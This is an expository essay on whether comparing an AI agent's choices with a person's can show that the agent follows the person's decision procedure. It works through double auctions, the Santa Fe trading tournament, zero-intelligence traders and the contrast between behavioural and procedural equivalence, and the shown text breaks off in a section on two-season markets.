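# Testing whether an AI agent reproduces a person's decision procedure by comparing their choices

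## Double auctions, trading strategies and the test in outline

A tester can check whether a computer program decides as a particular person does by recording the person's choices in a series of situations, putting the program in the same or similar situations, and counting how often the two act alike. In 2005, Daniel, Muchnik and Solomon proposed such a comparison in *Traders imprint themselves by adaptively updating their own avatar*. Their "avatars" were programs that people designed to trade for them in a simulated stock market. They suggested that an avatar would count as a faithful replica of its owner's decision making if it acted as the owner would have acted.

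The same question now comes up for AI agents. Language models already negotiate, set prices and bid (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026, *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*), and the person who delegates this work often cannot see how the agent makes its decisions. Comparing choices would be an attractive alternative to inspecting the agent, if matching choices could show as much as the avatar proposal assumed. The avatars traded in a double auction, the type of market described next.

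### How a double auction works

In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks at the same time, and a trade occurs when one side accepts the other's price. The New York Stock Exchange uses a version of this format. There is no standard set of rules, according to *Double Auction Market*, a page in EconPort's online economics handbook, and experimenters have tried many variants.

The Santa Fe Institute's *Double Auction Tournament* (1989), the manual for a contest between trading programs, gives an unusually explicit set of rules. Its market alternates between a bidding step and a trading step. In the bidding step, every trader may post a price. The highest bid becomes the standing bid and the lowest ask becomes the standing ask. After that, any new bid must be higher and any new ask lower. In the trading step, the buyer who holds the standing bid may accept the standing ask,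 and the seller who holds the standing ask may accept the standing bid. If both try to accept, a random draw decides which request goes through. After a trade, both standing prices lapse and bidding starts again.

Each trader also has a private value, which only that trader knows. A buyer's private value is the most they can pay without a loss, and a seller's is the least they can accept without a loss. A buyer with private value v who pays a price p earns v − p, and a seller with private value c who sells at p earns p − c.

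The table shows three rounds of bidding among three buyers and three sellers, each with one unit to buy or sell. The bids, the asks and Seller 1's private value of 100 come from the manual's example. The other private values, in brackets, are illustrative. The standing bid and ask are in bold.

| Round | Buyer 1 (240) | Buyer 2 (160) | Buyer 3 (300) | Seller 1 (100) | Seller 2 (180) | Seller 3 (260) |
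|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | **75** | 60 | **410** | 500 | 450 |
| 2 | 100 | 85 | **130** | 350 | **330** | 400 |
| 3 | 150 | 140 | **175** | **250** | 275 | 320 |

After the first round, Seller 1 could sell to Buyer 2 at 75, but she would lose 25, so she waits. After the second round, only Buyer 3 and Seller 2 may accept, and either would lose money by doing so. In the third round, Seller 1 leads again and the standing bid is 175. She accepts it and earns 175 − 100 = 75, while Buyer 3 earns 300 − 175 = 125. If Buyer 3 had accepted her ask of 250 instead, Seller 1 would have earned 150 and Buyer 3 only 50. Each earns more if the other accepts, but a trader who holds out may lose the lead to a rival in the next round.

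### Equilibrium and efficiency

Economists predict that such a market will reach a competitive equilibrium, a price at which buyers want to buy exactly as many units as sellers want to sell. At a price of 210, Buyers 1 and 3 are willing to buy and Sellers 1 and 2 are willing to sell, so two units change hands and everyone willing to trade at that price does so. Any price from 180 to 240 gives the same result. At 170 there would be two willing buyers and one willing seller, and at 250 one willing buyer and two willing sellers.

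Allocative efficiency measures how much of the possible gain the traders actually realise:

efficiency = total profit of all traders ÷ largest total profit possible

When a buyer and a seller trade, their joint profit is (v − p) + (p − c) = v − c, which doesn't depend on the price. Total profit is largest when the two buyers with the highest values trade with the two sellers with the lowest costs, which yields (300 + 240) − (100 + 180) = 260. Buyer 3 and Seller 1 have already earned 200 of that. If Buyer 1 then buys from Seller 2 at, say, 210, they add the remaining 60, and efficiency is 100 percent, even though the first trade was at 175, outside the equilibrium range.

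A market can be less efficient even when more people trade. If Buyer 3 had bought from Seller 3, Buyer 1 from Seller 2 and Buyer 2 from Seller 1, all six would have traded without a loss, but their total profit would have been 40 + 60 + 60 = 160, about 62 percent of the maximum possible.

No trader can work out the equilibrium price, because that requires knowing everyone's private values, so it was unclear whether people would trade near it. Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, gave participants in a classroom market cards with private values and let them call out bids and asks. In his first experiment, the predicted equilibrium price was $2.00. The average price rose from $1.80 in the first trading period to $2.03 in the fifth, and the typical distance of individual prices from $2.00 fell from 11.8 to 3.5 percent of that price.

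### Decision points and strategies

Equilibrium and efficiency describe the whole market, but testing whether a program trades like a person requires a description of what one trader does. The natural unit for that description is the decision point, which consists of a moment when a trader must choose an action and everything the trader knows at that moment. Seller 1 was at a decision point when Buyer 3's bid of 175 stood against her ask of 250. She knew her private value, the two standing prices and all the earlier bids and asks, but not what the unit was worth to Buyer 3.

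A strategy is a rule that covers every decision point. Chalamish, Sarne and Kraus (2008), in *Programming Agents as a Means of Capturing Self-Strategy*, write it as a function

S : DP → A

where DP is the set of all decision points in a game and A the set of actions. The Santa Fe Institute's contestants had to supply something very close to this function in code. At each round of bidding the market software ran a buyer program's "bid" routine, which could consult the state of the market and some of its history and had to return a price, or zero for no bid.

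Some traders do not always act the same way at the same decision point. To allow for them, let S(a | d) be the probability of taking action a at decision point d, with the probabilities at each d adding to one. The plain function is the special case in which one action at each d has probability one.

Memory needs no new notation, because past trades are part of what a trader knows and so part of d. It does matter how far back the trader looks. Gjerstad and Dickhaut (1995), in *Price Formation in Double Auctions*, modelled traders who remember only the bids and asks leading up to the last L trades. A seller in the model estimates the chance p(a) that some buyer will take an ask of a:

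p(a) = (accepted bids and asks at a or above) ÷ (accepted bids and asks at a or above + rejected asks at a or below)

The seller then looks for the remembered price with the highest expected profit, (a − c) × p(a).

Suppose buyers have rejected an ask of 200, accepted one of 180, rejected one of 250 and accepted one of 220, in that order, and the seller's private value is 100. A seller who remembers both trades believes that an ask of 180 is certain to sell and that an ask of 220 has a one-half chance. The expected profit is 80 at 180, 60 at 220 and lower at the other two prices, so the seller favours 180. A seller who remembers only the latest trade has forgotten the rejection at 200, believes that 220 is certain to sell, and favours 220. Both sellers follow the same rule in the same market, but an observer who didn't know how much each remembered would probably attribute the difference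 to temperament.

Gjerstad and Dickhaut also added randomness. Their traders draw the final price at random from an interval around the price they favour, because in simulations without this draw the traders tried too few prices and the market became unstable.

### The test in four steps

With these terms, the comparison that Daniel and colleagues had in mind comes to this:

1. Record a person's choices, each with its decision point.
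2. Put the agent at the same decision points, or at comparable ones.
3. Count the matches. The agreement rate is the number of matches divided by the number of decision points.
4. If the rate is high enough, infer that the agent decides as the person does.

Seller 1 made five decisions in the table. She asked 410, 350 and 250, declined a bid of 75 and accepted one of 175. An agent that asked 410, 340 and 250 at the same points and declined both bids would match three of her five decisions, or 60 percent, if prices had to be identical. If the tester treats prices within five percent of each other as equal, 340 matches 350 and the rate rises to 80 percent. The result therefore depends partly on the tolerance the tester chooses. In a betting game, Chalamish and colleagues counted two bets as the same if they differed by no more than 20 percent, and acknowledged that this figure was arbitrary.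 When an agent made random choices, they ran it 100 times on each recorded session and averaged the scores.

The count also gives every decision the same weight. The imagined agent seems to copy Seller 1 fairly well because it matches 80 percent of her decisions, but it gets wrong the one decision that earned her money.

Most of the difficulty lies in the fourth step. Seller 1's two responses to bids fit the rules "accept any profitable bid" and "accept once the profit reaches 50" equally well. The bid of 130 in the second round would have distinguished the two rules, but she did not hold the standing ask then, so she had no decision to make. A longer record would help fill such gaps, but it would not show whether an agent with the same strategy also reaches its choices by the same steps.

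### What a black-box tester may look at

A black-box test uses only an agent's inputs and outputs. The tester may choose the situations, invent market histories, present the same decision point repeatedly, and record every action, including a failure to bid. The tester may not read the agent's code or examine its internal state, such as the weights of a neural network.

Some language models write out their reasoning before they act. This text is output, but people read it to learn about the model's internal process. Struski and colleagues analysed such text from one model and found that words of urgency became more common when the model was about to trade. They considered the finding only suggestive, because the text might not reflect the computation that drives the decision. A strict black-box test would score the trade and ignore the written reasoning.

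Actual studies have been less strict. Chalamish and colleagues scored their agents on actions alone, but they also read the code, partly to find out which agents made random choices. When they later let authors revise their agents using logs of their own play, they read the code again to rule out programs that referred to specific situations in the log. A program that stored a person's recorded choices and played them back would match that record perfectly but have nothing to guide it in a new situation. A tester who cannot inspect the program has to guard against this in some other way, most obviously by withholding some of the person's decisions from whoever builds the agent.

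### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Researchers have set programs beside people in several ways, and only one of them is the test described above.

Some studies compare whole markets. Struski and colleagues reran Smith's first experiment with language models in place of his human traders. In the fifth round, prices in the most human-like of their three markets deviated from equilibrium by 11.7 percent, compared with 3.5 percent in Smith's. This gap is some evidence that the agents do not trade as Smith's participants did, though the rules of the two experiments also differed. Miller, Palmer and Rust (1992) also reported market results for the Santa Fe tournament, where programs traded at close to 100 percent efficiency. Similar market results would be much weaker evidence that traders behave alike. Buyer 3 and Seller 1 add 200 to the total whether Seller 1 gives in at 175 or Buyer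 3 gives in at 250, so a market can be fully efficient whether Seller 1 is patient or impatient.

Researchers can also ask a program's author whether it matches their own behavior. As evidence for their avatars, Daniel and colleagues reported that participants generally confirmed at some point that the avatar behaved as they did. Owners are well placed to judge whether a program does what they had in mind, but they may be wrong about what they would have done in a moving market with money at stake.

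The four steps describe the third comparison, which is between a program's actions and its author's. Chalamish and colleagues made this comparison with 41 computer science students, who played four simple games and then wrote programs to play them. The games were blackjack, shopping for a television, a repeated lottery and a search for a parking space; none was a double auction. The researchers told 27 of the students to make their programs play as they themselves had played. Those students also estimated how closely their programs matched their own play, but their estimates were poor predictors of the agreement that the researchers counted.

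## What it means to follow the same decision procedure

An agreement rate describes choices that a person and an agent have already made. Daniel and colleagues wanted to conclude something about the process behind those choices. Someone who says that an agent decides as a person does may mean any of four things:

1. The agent chose as the person did at the decision points in the test.
2. The agent would choose as the person would at every decision point in a stated range. Such an agent is a behavioural replica of the person over that range.
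3. The agent also reaches its choices by the same steps as the person, which makes it a procedural replica.
4. The agent would also change its choices as the person would after new experience, new incentives or a new goal.

Each claim adds something to the ones above it. A test observes only the first, and the rest is inference.

### Two rules that agree until costs change

Suppose a buyer wants several units, each worth 260 to her. She estimates the equilibrium price by averaging the last three trade prices, and she accepts an ask if it is no more than 5 above that average. An agent that trades for her uses a simpler rule and accepts once the gap between the standing bid and the standing ask is 10 or less, provided the ask is not above 260. Other buyers post the bids, and any buyer can accept the standing ask (the Santa Fe rules reserved this for the holder of the standing bid), so she and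 the agent can differ only in when they accept.

| Last three trades | Average | Standing bid | Standing ask | Gap | Buyer | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 206, 210, 214 | 210 | 170 | 250 | 80 | waits | waits |
| 206, 210, 214 | 210 | 190 | 230 | 40 | waits | waits |
| 206, 210, 214 | 210 | 204 | 212 | 8 | accepts | accepts |
| 210, 214, 212 | 212 | 180 | 240 | 60 | waits | waits |
| 210, 214, 212 | 212 | 198 | 222 | 24 | waits | waits |
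| 210, 214, 212 | 212 | 207 | 213 | 6 | accepts | accepts |

The agreement rate is 100 percent, and more sessions of this kind would probably not lower it much. In a settled market, bids and asks tend to meet near the price others have been trading at, so a small gap and a normal price usually occur together.

Now suppose sellers' costs jump. The last three trades average 213, another buyer is bidding 242, and a seller is asking 248. The gap is only 6, so the agent accepts the ask and earns 12. The buyer will pay no more than 218, so she waits. If costs fall instead, and the bid is 150 and the ask is 180, she accepts at once and earns 80, while the agent waits for the gap of 30 to narrow.

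The disagreement doesn't last long. After other traders have made deals at 244, 246 and 248, the buyer's average is 246 and she will pay up to 251, so she and the agent agree again about an ask of 248. Even a record that includes a shock may therefore contain only a few decisions on which the two rules differ.

So the agent is a behavioural replica of the buyer over settled markets, but not over markets in which costs jump. In *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gives an example of how a narrow range of observations can mislead. An observer records electrical pulses from a mysterious box. When a double pulse and a single pulse occur together, the double one comes first, except after one longer signal, when the order reverses. A simple program could reproduce this pattern, but the box is sending English text in Morse code, where a double pulse is the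 letter i and a single pulse the letter e, and the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sent French or German, the pattern would disappear. Pylyshyn concludes that the pattern reveals almost nothing about how the box works. The buyer's record has a similar weakness, because the link between small gaps and normal prices is a fact about the market and not about her.

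### The same choices by different steps

A tester who thought of trying a cost shock would catch the gap rule. But some agents differ from the buyer in their steps and never in their choices. The buyer adds the last three prices, p₁, p₂ and p₃, divides by three, and accepts an ask a (up to her limit of 260) if

a ≤ (p₁ + p₂ + p₃) ÷ 3 + 5

A second agent keeps a running total T of the last three prices. After each trade it adds the new price and subtracts the oldest. It accepts, up to the same limit, if

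3a ≤ T + 15

Multiplying the buyer's condition by three gives the agent's condition, so the two agree at every decision point. Yet the agent never calculates an average or holds an estimate of the equilibrium price. A third agent looks up stored answers instead of calculating. If prices are whole numbers from 1 to 500, there are 500⁴, or 62.5 billion, combinations of an ask and three past prices, and a programmer could in principle store the right answer to each.

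David Marr's *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982) introduced a distinction between three levels of describing a machine, using a supermarket cash register as an example. The most abstract level is what the register computes and why. It computes addition, partly because the order in which a customer presents the goods should not affect the bill. The second level is how the register adds: it represents numbers in some notation and follows an algorithm, such as starting with the rightmost digits and carrying. The third level is the hardware, such as wires or gears. A child who adds on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register with completely different hardware.

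The buyer and the last two agents compute the same thing by different algorithms. A procedural replica would have to match her algorithm but not her hardware, so it could run in software. The levels may not be this clearly separated. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, considered the division into three levels promising but also misleading.

Pylyshyn calls this the contrast between weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. According to Dawson's textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, strongly equivalent systems must also use the same algorithm and build it from the same basic operations. The agent with the running total is weakly equivalent to the buyer but apparently not strongly equivalent.

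In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block made the best-known argument that the difference between giving the same responses and following the same procedure matters. He imagined a machine that converses by typing. Only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed in an hour, so a large team of programmers could in principle list every string in which one party's contributions are sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random a listed string that begins with it and types that string's second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine does the same with the strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on. If the programmers chose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give, the machine would converse as she does for an hour, whatever the judge typed. Block wrote that it nevertheless "has the intelligence of a toaster".

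Block was arguing about intelligence. He did not think that an intelligent being must process information as people do, and he said it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent merely because their minds worked differently. Comparing procedures requires only a more modest conclusion. The machine could give all of Aunt Bertha's replies without taking any of the steps by which she arrives at them, so a machine that reproduces her behaviour need not reproduce her procedure. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour and not because of its inner processes. Even if this is right, the conclusion about procedures holds, because the machine searches a list and Aunt Bertha does not.

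Block estimated that his machine would need around 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered the objection that nobody could build it by saying that he was refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence, for which a logically possible counterexample is enough. But size does matter when testing a real agent. For a buyer who averages ten past prices instead of three, the table would need 500¹¹ entries, or about 5 × 10²⁹. An agent that kept matching her choices in newly invented situations could not be looking them up in a complete table of that size. The tester would therefore learn something about the agent's process from its choices alone, but not very much, because the running total needs hardly any memory and would also pass.

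Even an agent that averages prices exactly as the buyer does may choose differently from her when circumstances change. Suppose the last three trades were at 213, 258 and 258, and the buyer hears that both trades at 258 were shams, arranged by one person with two accounts to push up the price. The agent accepts an ask of 240 because it is below the average of 243. The buyer ignores the two sham trades and waits. One could reply that her procedure always included a check that the trades were genuine, which no earlier situation had called for, so the agent never had her whole procedure. Either way, the agent's builder could have copied every step she had used so far and still not have known what she would do next.

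### Evidence from timing, errors and speech

Psychologists who model human thought have the same difficulty, since they too see only what people do. Some concluded that they could never establish more than weak equivalence. Pylyshyn, in *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984), answered that a model has to produce the person's solution to a problem, while other behaviour, such as the time the person took or a remark made along the way, is evidence of how the person produced it.

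Response times are the most common evidence of this sort. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) already treated a problem-solving program as a theory that predicts which problems a person will solve and the relative time each will take. A later experiment by Saul Sternberg, which Dawson describes, shows how timing can separate procedures that give identical answers. Participants memorised a short list and then said whether a given item was on it. Someone who stops on finding the item will give the same answers as someone who always checks the whole list, but each additional item on the list should slow them down differently. If the given item is not on the list, both check everything. If it is, the person who stops early checks only about half the list on average, so each additional item should add only half as much time as it does when the given item is absent. Sternberg found that each additional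 item slowed "yes" answers as much as "no" answers, which suggested that people check the whole list.

In Pylyshyn's view, the useful evidence is how the time or number of steps varies with the input. The total time means little because it depends on the machine. In the trading example, a tester could ask for estimates based on three, six and twelve past trades. An agent that adds up all the prices each time needs more steps as the number of trades grows, while an agent that keeps a running total does not. Pylyshyn called systems whose effort varies in the same way "complexity equivalent" and considered this necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence.

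Errors can be just as informative. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will answer 26 to 52 − 38 and make the same kind of mistake on other problems. Pylyshyn cites research on children's arithmetic that explained seemingly random mistakes of this kind with a large number of detailed rules, without using response times or spoken reports. Marr observed more generally that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they lack critical information. He and Tomaso Poggio gave up their first account of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes mainly because of evidence from experiments on perception, but kept their theory of what the brain computes. A tester could try something similar with the traders by hiding the record of past prices. The gap rule would still work, but the averaging buyer would not have the prices it needs.

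People can also describe their reasoning as they go. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon recorded people thinking aloud while they solved problems, and looked for the smallest set of operations that could explain most of the moves from one state of knowledge to the next. If the buyer mutters that units have been going for about 212, that is evidence that she uses an average, which the agent with the running total never computes. Pylyshyn warned that people sometimes rationalise after the fact and often leave out steps, so she may have taken a step she didn't mention.

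All of this evidence depends on assumptions about internal processes. Sternberg's inference works only if checking one item takes about as long as checking another. An agent built to imitate people could learn their delays along with their choices, and Pylyshyn pointed out that a model that merely calculates response time as another output does not explain it, however well the numbers fit. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* goes further, arguing that neither timings nor spoken reports can decide between rival models of a mental process unless each type of state in the model corresponds to a type of brain state, so psychologists have to study the procedure and the brain together. That may be too pessimistic about Sternberg's experiment, which does seem to count against at least one simple kind of search. But it is a fair warning against using timing as a substitute for examining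 the internal process.

### If a procedure is only a set of dispositions

Some philosophers would reject the search for hidden steps. Gilbert Ryle held that having a disposition is not being in some particular inner state. A glass's brittleness, for example, is its tendency to break easily, not a further thing that causes the breaking. Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, argued that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker of a language, we could credit it with knowing the language as rightly as we credit a human being, however different its mechanism. On this view, a trading procedure is nothing more than a complete set of statements of the form "in this situation, the buyer would do that", which is the strategy S written out as a list. An agent that is a behavioural replica over every possible situation therefore has the buyer's procedure.

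This view has a lot in its favor. It is strict enough that the gap rule fails even if costs never jump, because the list includes what the agent would do if they jumped. It also fits what most people want from an agent that trades for them. If the agent would make the same trades as the buyer in every market, she loses nothing if it adds up the prices differently.

Steps are also hard to define. Keeping a running total could be a different procedure from averaging, or the same one without the division. Newell and Simon saw that an analyst can err by hiding the real thinking inside one large operation, or by dividing the process so finely that the plan behind it is lost. Pylyshyn conceded that there is no neutral way to describe a mental process, since every algorithm presupposes a set of basic operations, and that what counts as basic depends on the theory.

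It is hard to decide what belongs on the list. If it contains only choices, the buyer and the stored table decide in the same way, even though she slows down when she has ten prices to average and the table does not. If it also contains response times, arithmetic slips and answers to questions about her reasoning, the table no longer qualifies. But then counting matching actions cannot show whether two agents decide in the same way, because the count leaves out everything else on the list. Goals raise a similar problem, because describing what the buyer would do if she wanted something else requires entries such as "with this goal, in this situation, she would do that". Block allowed behaviourists to mention inner states in this way, but expected some readers to feel that a genuine behaviourist could not do so.

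The steps also matter for a practical reason, even to someone who believes that only choices matter in the end. A tester sees only a sample of the agent's choices and must infer the rest. A tester who knows that the agent watches the gap also knows, before any shock occurs, that it will overpay when costs jump. The dispositional view seems right about what a user needs from an agent, but the steps are still relevant to finding out whether the agent provides it.

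### Habit and a change of method

A buyer who has accepted at small gaps for years and no longer thinks about it seems to fit the dispositional view very well. Hardly anything happens between her seeing the prices and accepting, so an agent that accepts in the same situations appears to leave nothing out. It may even copy her better than an agent based on her own description. Daniel and colleagues noticed after a few runs that their avatars captured only the conscious part of people's decisions, because the method left hardly any room for intuition or improvisation. If the buyer sincerely believes that she looks for a fair price, she will write an avatar that averages past trades, and it will go wrong when costs jump. An agent fitted to her choices in a variety of markets would avoid that mistake.

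A new incentive is a harder case for this view. Suppose the exchange introduces a fee of 60 on each purchase. A unit at 212 used to earn the buyer 48 and now loses her 12. A buyer who works out her profit each time will stop at once, whereas one who acts on habit may well make a few more purchases before she notices. Their records before the fee could be identical. Ryle's followers would rightly say that the two had different dispositions all along, but we could have told them apart in advance only by knowing how each reached her choices.

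A buyer may also change her method halfway. In the session shown in the table, she watches the gap until her first purchase and averages past prices after it. Her six choices are the same as before. On the dispositional view she has still changed, because she would have accepted the ask of 248 at the start and refused it by the end. But if she switches from averaging to keeping a running total, she would make the same choice in every situation before and after, so a list of choices would not show the change. She would probably say that she had found a quicker way to decide, and timing her might confirm this. This is the clearest case for treating steps as distinct from choices.

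Because past trades are part of every decision point, the change from gap to average can also be described as a single strategy of watching the gap until the first purchase and then averaging. This fits the session, but it implies that she will go back to watching the gap at the start of the next one, whereas someone who has learned a better method would presumably keep it. The participants in the avatar experiments did change in this way. According to Daniel and colleagues, competition drove them to keep refining their strategies and making them more complicated. A tester who compares an avatar with its owner therefore has to decide which version of the owner the avatar is supposed to match, and record the owner's choices before her strategy changes again.

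## The Santa Fe tournament and the comparison of whole markets

Fifteen years before the avatar experiment, people wrote programs to trade in a double auction for prize money in a tournament at the Santa Fe Institute. One of the questions the organisers had was whether the programs would behave like human traders. The tournament and the experiments that followed it produced plenty of evidence about prices and profits, but much less about whether any program trades as a person does.

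### The tournament

John Rust, John Miller and Richard Palmer took inspiration partly from Robert Axelrod's tournament between programs that played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. The Santa Fe Institute invited up to 100 entries, in C, Fortran or Pascal, for a contest in March 1990. The organisers promised to divide $10,000 in prize money, part of it from IBM, in proportion to the trading profit each program earned over many games.

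The markets alternated between bidding steps and trading steps, under the rules described earlier. Each trader had up to four units to buy or sell, each with its own private value. These values stayed the same over a series of trading periods, so a program could use what it learned in one period to trade better in the next. The organisers supplied working traders with a simple strategy, so an entrant could replace just the routines that chose a bid or decided whether to accept one, instead of writing a whole program. People with internet access could also test their programs against others on the Santa Fe Token Exchange, a practice market that ran every hour.

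*Characterizing effective trading strategies* (Rust, Miller and Palmer, 1994) analysed 30 programs that took part in the tournament in 1990 and 1991. Prices typically converged to the competitive equilibrium, and the markets were close to 100 percent efficient, as Miller and colleagues had already reported. Surprisingly, a simple rule of thumb earned significantly more, in a wide range of markets, than programs that predicted future prices statistically, calculated an optimal bid or learned from experience with elaborate algorithms.

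### Kaplan's rule

The economist Todd Kaplan wrote the winning program. Rawat (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Double Auctions*, sums up its strategy in one line: it does not bid until the gap between bid and ask closes, then "jumps in and steals the deal". For a buyer, the rule works roughly like this:

1. Stay out of the bidding while the standing bid and the standing ask are far apart.
2. Jump in if the ask is lower than every price in the previous trading period. Also jump in if the gap has become small, the ask is no higher than the highest price in the previous period, and buying would leave a reasonable profit. If time has nearly run out, settle for any price that avoids a loss.
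3. To jump in, bid the same price as the standing ask. This makes the buyer the holder of the standing bid, and under the Santa Fe rules only that buyer may accept the ask.
4. Accept the ask in the trading step that follows.

A seller does the reverse.

An example in the Santa Fe manual shows the advantage of Kaplan's rule. After Seller 1 sells her first unit at 175, bidding starts again. The standing bid and ask are 80 and 250 after the next bidding step, then 125 and 225, then 180 and 200. Suppose a fourth buyer follows Kaplan's rule, her unit is worth 260 to her, prices in the previous period ranged from 190 to 230, and she considers a gap small if it is no more than 10 percent of the ask. She does nothing while the gap shrinks from 170 to 100 to 20. A gap of 20 is 10 percent of the ask, so she is now ready to bid 200 and buy the unit for a profit of 60. In the manual, Buyer 3 holds the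 bid of 180 and immediately accepts the ask of 200. If he had waited one more step, the fourth buyer could have taken the unit after he and the other buyers had done all the haggling. The price would have been 200 either way, so a chart of prices would look the same with or without her.

The manual had described a very similar strategy before the contest began, in which a trader would "hang behind" the leaders until a trade seemed imminent and then jump in. It said this would require good knowledge of how the others were likely to behave. Kaplan's program needed very little such knowledge, because the closing gap showed that a trade was near.

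The rule needs other traders who are willing to haggle. If everyone followed it, nobody would bid until the period was almost over, and there would be no narrowing gap to watch. Its success in the tournament therefore depended partly on the other programs. It is also a more sophisticated version of the gap rule that matched the averaging buyer in settled markets and failed when costs jumped. Someone who saw Kaplan's program buy only at normal prices might easily conclude that it was estimating what a unit was worth.

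### A question the tournament left open

One of the Santa Fe Institute's questions for the tournament was "Can the behavior of the computerized strategies be easily distinguished from human players?" The abstracts of the two papers on the tournament describe how the markets performed and which programs earned the most. Neither mentions a comparison with human players, so it probably wasn't a major part of the work.

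The organisers had most of what they needed to compare entrants with their own programs. Their software included a "human player", an interface through which a person could trade against the programs under the same rules. They could have recorded an entrant's decisions there and then put that entrant's program in the same position. This would have been a better test for finding a replica than the one in the manual, because a program that observers cannot tell from a human trader may resemble some people, or people on average, without resembling its author.

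We have little reason to expect the programs to resemble the entrants who wrote them, because the organisers paid for profit. An entrant might tend to lose patience towards the end of a trading period and accept poor prices, and a faithful program would do the same. But if leaving out this weakness raised the program's profit by a quarter, it would raise the prize by about a quarter too, so an entrant who knew about the weakness would have good reason to leave it out. The practice market strengthened this incentive, because entrants could see what lost money against other programs and change it, whether or not the change made the program more like them.

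Some of the entrants' own habits probably survived in their programs. The organisers hoped for "rules-of-thumb" as well as complicated algorithms, and solicited entries from business students, economists and possibly professional traders, who might well have begun with what they would do themselves. An entrant convinced by the final program might even have started to trade like it. But a ranking by profit doesn't show whether a program won because its author trades well or because it does something its author never could, such as watching every price without losing concentration.

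A later project, the Arizona Token Exchange (1992), brought people into the market. In December 1992, it advertised for people to trade over the internet for real money, starting on 1 January 1993, against opponents chosen from more than 30 programs. These included winners of the Santa Fe tournament, as well as neural networks and genetic algorithms. Rust, Miller and Palmer developed the exchange with Vernon Smith, the author of the 1962 classroom study, and two of his colleagues at the University of Arizona.

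The exchange measured each person's profit as a percentage of what that person would have earned if all trades had taken place at the competitive equilibrium price. In the table of Seller 1's market, that price is 210. Seller 1 would have earned 110 at that price but actually earned 75, a score of 68 percent. Buyer 3 earned 125 instead of 90, a score of 139 percent. The organisers paid each trader a fixed fee, adding a bonus for each point above 100 or deducting a penalty for each point below, so a bad session could cost a trader money.

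The purpose was to see whether people could learn to exploit the programs' limitations, so they were usually told which programs they faced. A test of whether people could recognise a program from its trading would have had to withhold this information. Still, the exchange would have produced a record of individual human decisions in markets that could be run again with a program in the person's place, which is most of what a comparison of choices requires. The organisers evidently intended to publish analyses, since they asked applicants whether they wished to remain anonymous in them, but no published results have been found.

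### Efficient markets without intelligent traders

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder showed in 1993 why programs do not necessarily trade like people even if their markets reach the same prices and the same efficiency. The Santa Fe tournament had inspired them to try the opposite of a sophisticated program. *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders* (Miller, 2002) describes how they filled a double auction with programs that chose prices at random. Every price in a fixed range was equally likely, and the only restriction was that no program could make a trade that would lose money. The programs, which Gode and Sunder called "zero-intelligence" traders, had no memory and did not learn.

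Markets of these traders were close to 100 percent efficient, about the same as markets of people. Rawat got a similar result in a simulation of the Santa Fe market with four buyers and four sellers, where random traders reached 98.7 percent efficiency.

Suppose that random bids range from 0 to 400 and that Seller 2, whose private value is 180, is asking exactly 180. Buyer 3 can pay up to 300, so any bid from 180 to 300 buys the unit without a loss, and a random bid falls in that interval 30 percent of the time. Buyer 1 can pay up to 240 and has a 15 percent chance. Buyer 2 can pay only 160 and has no chance. The buyers with the most to gain therefore tend to trade first, although none of them is trying to. The ban on losses and the rules of the market produce this order, which an observer might attribute to the traders themselves.

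Sunder later wrote that efficiency is "largely independent of variations in individual behavior" under classical conditions. If he is right, near-perfect efficiency in the Santa Fe tournament is hardly any evidence of how its programs made decisions, let alone of whether they decided as people do.

Prices are somewhat more informative than efficiency. Random traders' prices vary more than people's, and because the traders learn nothing, their prices do not settle down from one period to the next. Rawat, drawing on earlier experiments, adds that the standing bid changed hands less often among random traders than it does among people. So a careful observer who had more than an efficiency figure could tell a market of random traders from a human one.

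Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten made a related criticism in 1997. They showed that the average price among random traders approaches equilibrium only in special cases that depend on the shapes of supply and demand. They proposed a slightly cleverer program, "zero-intelligence plus" or ZIP, to find out how little intelligence a trader needs for prices to converge reliably.

A ZIP seller with private value c sets its asking price p by adding a profit margin m:

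p = c × (1 + m)

Suppose c is 100 and m is 0.5, so the program asks 150. If it observes a trade at 170, it could evidently have asked for more, so it raises its margin enough to move its price a fraction of the way to 170. Ignoring a small random element and a term that smooths the changes, a learning rate of 0.3 gives a new price of 150 + 0.3 × 20 = 156 and a new margin of 0.56. If buyers reject an ask lower than its own, the program lowers its margin. ZIP buyers make the same adjustments in the opposite direction.

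Cliff and Bruten showed that random choice is not enough to reproduce human prices in general, but that a program that makes small corrections to a single number can do so in the markets they simulated. This makes it easier to rule out random traders as a model of people, but hardly any easier to infer how a trader decides from the behaviour of the market. De Luca and Cliff, in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, wrote that this result proved Gode and Sunder wrong, which is too strong if it means that efficiency is a good sign of intelligent trading after all.

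The traders that Gjerstad and Dickhaut designed estimate the chance that someone will accept a given price, which ZIP traders do not do. Yet simulations of both kinds of trader produced price movements and efficiency similar to those of human markets, according to *Speed traps* (Peng, Shachat and colleagues, 2023). This similarity therefore doesn't show which procedure people follow, if either. *IEL-CDA Model* (Anufriev, Arifovic and colleagues, 2023) notes that no universally accepted theory of how prices form in a double auction has survived experimental testing, especially for the first trading period.

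### A market that requires planning

Differences between traders that don't show up in an easy market can show up in a more demanding one. Ross Miller put random traders into a two-season market that he, Charles Plott and Vernon Smith had first tested on students in the 1970s. Demand is higher in the second season, but buyers can buy units in the first season and save them. If they save four, the equilibrium price is $1.70 in both seasons. If they save none, it is $1.40 in the first and $2.00 in the second.

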